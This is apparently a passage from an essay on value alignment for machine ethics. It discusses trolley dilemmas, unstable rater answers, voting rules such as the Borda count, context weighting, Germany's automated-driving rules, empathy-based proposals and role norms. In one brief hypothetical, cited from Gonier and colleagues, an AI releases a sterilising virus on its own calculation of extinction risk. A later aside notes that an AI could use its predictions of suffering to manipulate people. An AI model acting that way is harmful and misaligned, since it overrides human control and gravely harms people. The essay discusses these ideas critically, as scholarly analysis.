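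Judgements are a better guide than choices to what a machine should do, because a machine that copies people's choices also copies their self-interest. But people can make a judgement without having to live with the result, and those who approve of a car that sacrifices its passenger often don't want to buy one. A machine that follows judgements may therefore require more of its users than they will accept. Designers need to know what people choose to predict how they will treat a machine, including whether they will switch it off or find a way around it.

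Researchers could also ask raters more directly what they would accept a machine doing to them. This differs from asking them to judge what a boss should do or to imagine being the boss, and it is closest to the situation most people will be in.

### Answers or reasons?

Rautenbach and Keet show how different reasons can lead to one answer in a trolley problem where an automatic system controls the tracks for a railway company. They work through four theories:

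- **Utilitarianism:** the system switches tracks, because one death is better than five.
- **Egoism on the company's behalf:** the system switches tracks, because five deaths make a worse headline and cost more profit.
- **Kantianism:** the system does nothing, because switching would use the worker merely as a means.
- **Divine command theory:** the system does nothing, because the commandment forbids killing.

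The third argument is doubtful, since the worker's body does not stop the train and his death is a side effect. But the first two show why answers are not enough. If the one worker were famous and the five were people whose deaths nobody would report, the egoist system would let the five die. A machine trained only on the original story can't learn which of the two policies to follow.

The same problem arises with human raters, since concern for the five and indifference to the man can both lead someone to accept the footbridge push. Designers could borrow from process dissociation by adding training stories in which the harm does little good. They could also ask raters for their reasons. Conitzer and colleagues propose that raters justify each ranking by saying how well the options satisfy principles from a fixed menu. The system would learn to score options on each principle separately,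 then learn how to combine the scores.

This would make disagreements easier to see, but the reasons people give may not be the ones that led to their judgments. When Hauser's team asked people why they judged two trolley cases differently, most could not name a relevant difference. Asking people to choose from a fixed list of principles would hide this problem, because even those who couldn't explain their judgment could pick one.

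### People change their answers

Using human answers as the target assumes that raters have settled views. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In controversial cases, people changed their answer 10% to 18% of the time. The researchers warn that a majority of 52.9% means little when answers are this unstable.

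That study had fewer than 50 participants in each part. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with up to five sessions over two weeks. In each session, people made 60 choices between two patients, who differed in features such as life years gained, children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order. On average, the 404 people analysed changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were least stable when several features favoured each patient.

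The figures may be too low for ordinary raters, because the analysis included only those of the 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. These people are probably more careful than most.

People may change their answers because they are thinking carefully. Answers were less stable when people considered more features and, slightly, when they took longer to respond. Some people simplified their approach over time, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone. A designer who drops inconsistent raters to get cleaner data could therefore be dropping some of the people who think hardest.

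How much instability matters depends on what the designer is building. Suppose 15% of the Liège spokespersons on each side changed their answer in a second session. The share giving up the job would fall only from 54% to 52.8%, because most of the changes would cancel out. But if news of rising unemployment, for example, led 15% of those who had given up the job to keep it, and nobody switched the other way, the share would fall to 46% and the majority label would change to keeping the job.

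A system that serves one person cannot average out inconsistent answers across many people. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and overall approach were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. They also ask whether such a system should follow a person's earlier or later answer. The later answer is better if the person has learned something, but the earlier one is better if they are merely tired.

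### Averaging and voting

In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a voting-based system for ethical decisions. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a simplified version. Researchers collect people's answers to simulated dilemmas, as the Moral Machine did, use them to model how each person weighs the options, and combine these individual models into one that guides the machine.

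Much of current AI training already works like an election held under the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. Applied to AI answers, the rule ranks each one by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that Bradley–Terry training produces this same ranking, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) also examines Borda voting, as part of asking which moral standards machines should follow in a society that holds many.

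The Borda count favors answers that most people find tolerable, but near-duplicates can change its result. Suppose 60 of 100 raters want a car to brake in a straight line and 40 want it to swerve, so braking wins. If a third option is added, to swerve while flashing the lights, and everyone likes it slightly less than swerving, the result changes. With two points for a first place and one for a second, braking gets 120 points (60 × 2) and swerving gets 140 (60 × 1 + 40 × 2), so swerving wins although nobody has changed their mind. This is a practical worry because language models produce many near-duplicate answers.

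Other voting rules have different faults. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable voting rules each pick a different winner. "Do what people want" is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses a rule, and that choice needs its own moral defence.

Survey answers may also not apply on real roads. Szabo and Modgil imagine people judging that a car in a narrow tunnel should crash into the wall, killing its passenger, to spare three pedestrians. The real tunnel turns out to be wide enough for an option those people never considered. The car could scrape along the wall, which might injure the passenger and would seriously hurt one pedestrian. With that option available, killing the passenger seems more like heroism than duty, even if it would still do the least harm overall.

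They also show that taking context into account can reverse a ranking on which all the theories agree. Their method weights each moral theory by its public support, then lowers the weight where the theory is unreliable, for instance because a robot can't predict an action's consequences. Suppose two theories have equal support. The first gives plan A 10 points and plan B 8, and the second gives them 2 and 1, so A ranks higher under both. If poor predictions cut the first theory's weight for plan A to 9%, A scores 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 2, or 2.7. Plan B keeps equal weights and scores higher, at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1, or 4.5.

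Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined with unequal weights. They don't think it counts against using context. In this example, though, A loses mainly because the second theory happens to use smaller numbers. No one can trust such a result without a way to put different theories on one scale, which the paper leaves aside.

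### Reflective and impartial judgements

One response to these problems is to target the answers people would give after careful thought. Philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls revise their judgements about cases and their general principles in light of each other until they fit together. Others ask what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. Tan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to turn such ideals into a working procedure.

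Experiments also suggest that more reflection may not produce agreement, because getting people to think harder about sacrificial dilemmas barely changes their answers. The veil-of-ignorance exercise does change them, but in the layoff story it would ask each person to imagine having a five-in-six chance of benefiting from the spokesperson's dismissal. Someone who thinks it wrong to single out one employee has no reason to accept that gamble as a test of whether the dismissal is right.

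Impartial exercises are still useful for removing self-interest. If spokespersons behind the veil favoured the group as often as bosses do, that would suggest self-interest explains most of the gap between the two roles. If they didn't, the designer would know that something else contributed to the gap.

### Official rules

Governments can also set rules directly. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission banned distinctions by age, sex or physical condition in unavoidable accidents. It also forbade weighing victims against one another, though it said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. The people who create the risk of driving, it said, must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The commission thought real dilemmas depend too much on the particular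 situation to be settled fully in advance.

Unlike a survey, the rule about uninvolved people protects a bystander on the pavement even if most car buyers would vote otherwise. People can also read the rules, argue about them and hold a manufacturer to them in court.

These rules leave gaps. A car that swerves towards one person to avoid five reduces the number of injuries, but it also seems to weigh one victim against others, and engineers have to decide which description applies. Rules can also produce bad results in situations their writers never imagined. Szabo and Modgil give the example of a rescue robot that is ordered to stop people from injuring each other, and so interrupts someone cutting open a victim's throat to help the victim breathe.

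Official rules also rest on people's judgement, here that of a small group of experts. Their advantage is that the experts had to give reasons and agree on a text, which crowd workers don't have to do.

### Building empathy into machines

Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, propose starting from the brain instead of from answers or rules. They argue that moral decisions depend on how an action affects others, that people understand these effects largely through empathy, and that a machine without empathy is by default a psychopath. They imagine an AI that calculates a 60% risk of human extinction from overpopulation and releases a virus that sterilises half of humanity. They suggest that most people would be appalled without needing any theory of rights.

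The example also shows what is wrong with the proposal. Gonier and colleagues expect people to think first of how the virus would affect themselves, then their loved ones, then society. A machine that copied this would show the same favouritism that Batson found when people who felt sorry for a child moved that child up a waiting list. Empathy also wouldn't settle what the machine should do in the footbridge case, because it could be directed at either the man or the five people.

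The comparison with psychopaths is misleading too. Callous people often understand others' feelings well enough, and this understanding, called cognitive empathy, has little connection with how people answer these dilemmas. Gonier and colleagues consider it crucial, and a machine does need it to predict whom its actions will hurt. But a system can predict suffering accurately and give it no weight in its decisions, or even use the prediction to manipulate people. Designers have to decide on other grounds what the system should do with the information.

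### Norms for the machine's job

Tan and colleagues argue that a machine should instead follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A driverless car, for example, should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Raters' answers then serve as information about how well a machine meets a standard. The researchers point out that much existing training already works this way, since developers ask raters whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

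In the layoff version of the trolley problem, participants choose whether one employee or five should lose their jobs. Norms for a staffing system would more likely forbid the offer itself, because it is a secret deal that takes effect immediately and lets one person decide without consulting the other employees. Participants can't raise that objection in a survey with only two options, so a larger sample wouldn't reveal it.

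Role norms don't remove the hard cases. If the company must cut jobs, someone still has to decide whose. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. Negotiation favours whoever can walk away, so a boss who can buy another staffing system has more influence over its rules than six employees who need their wages. Collecting answers separately from each role could partly make up for this by recording the objections of the people with the least bargaining power before anyone agrees on the standard.
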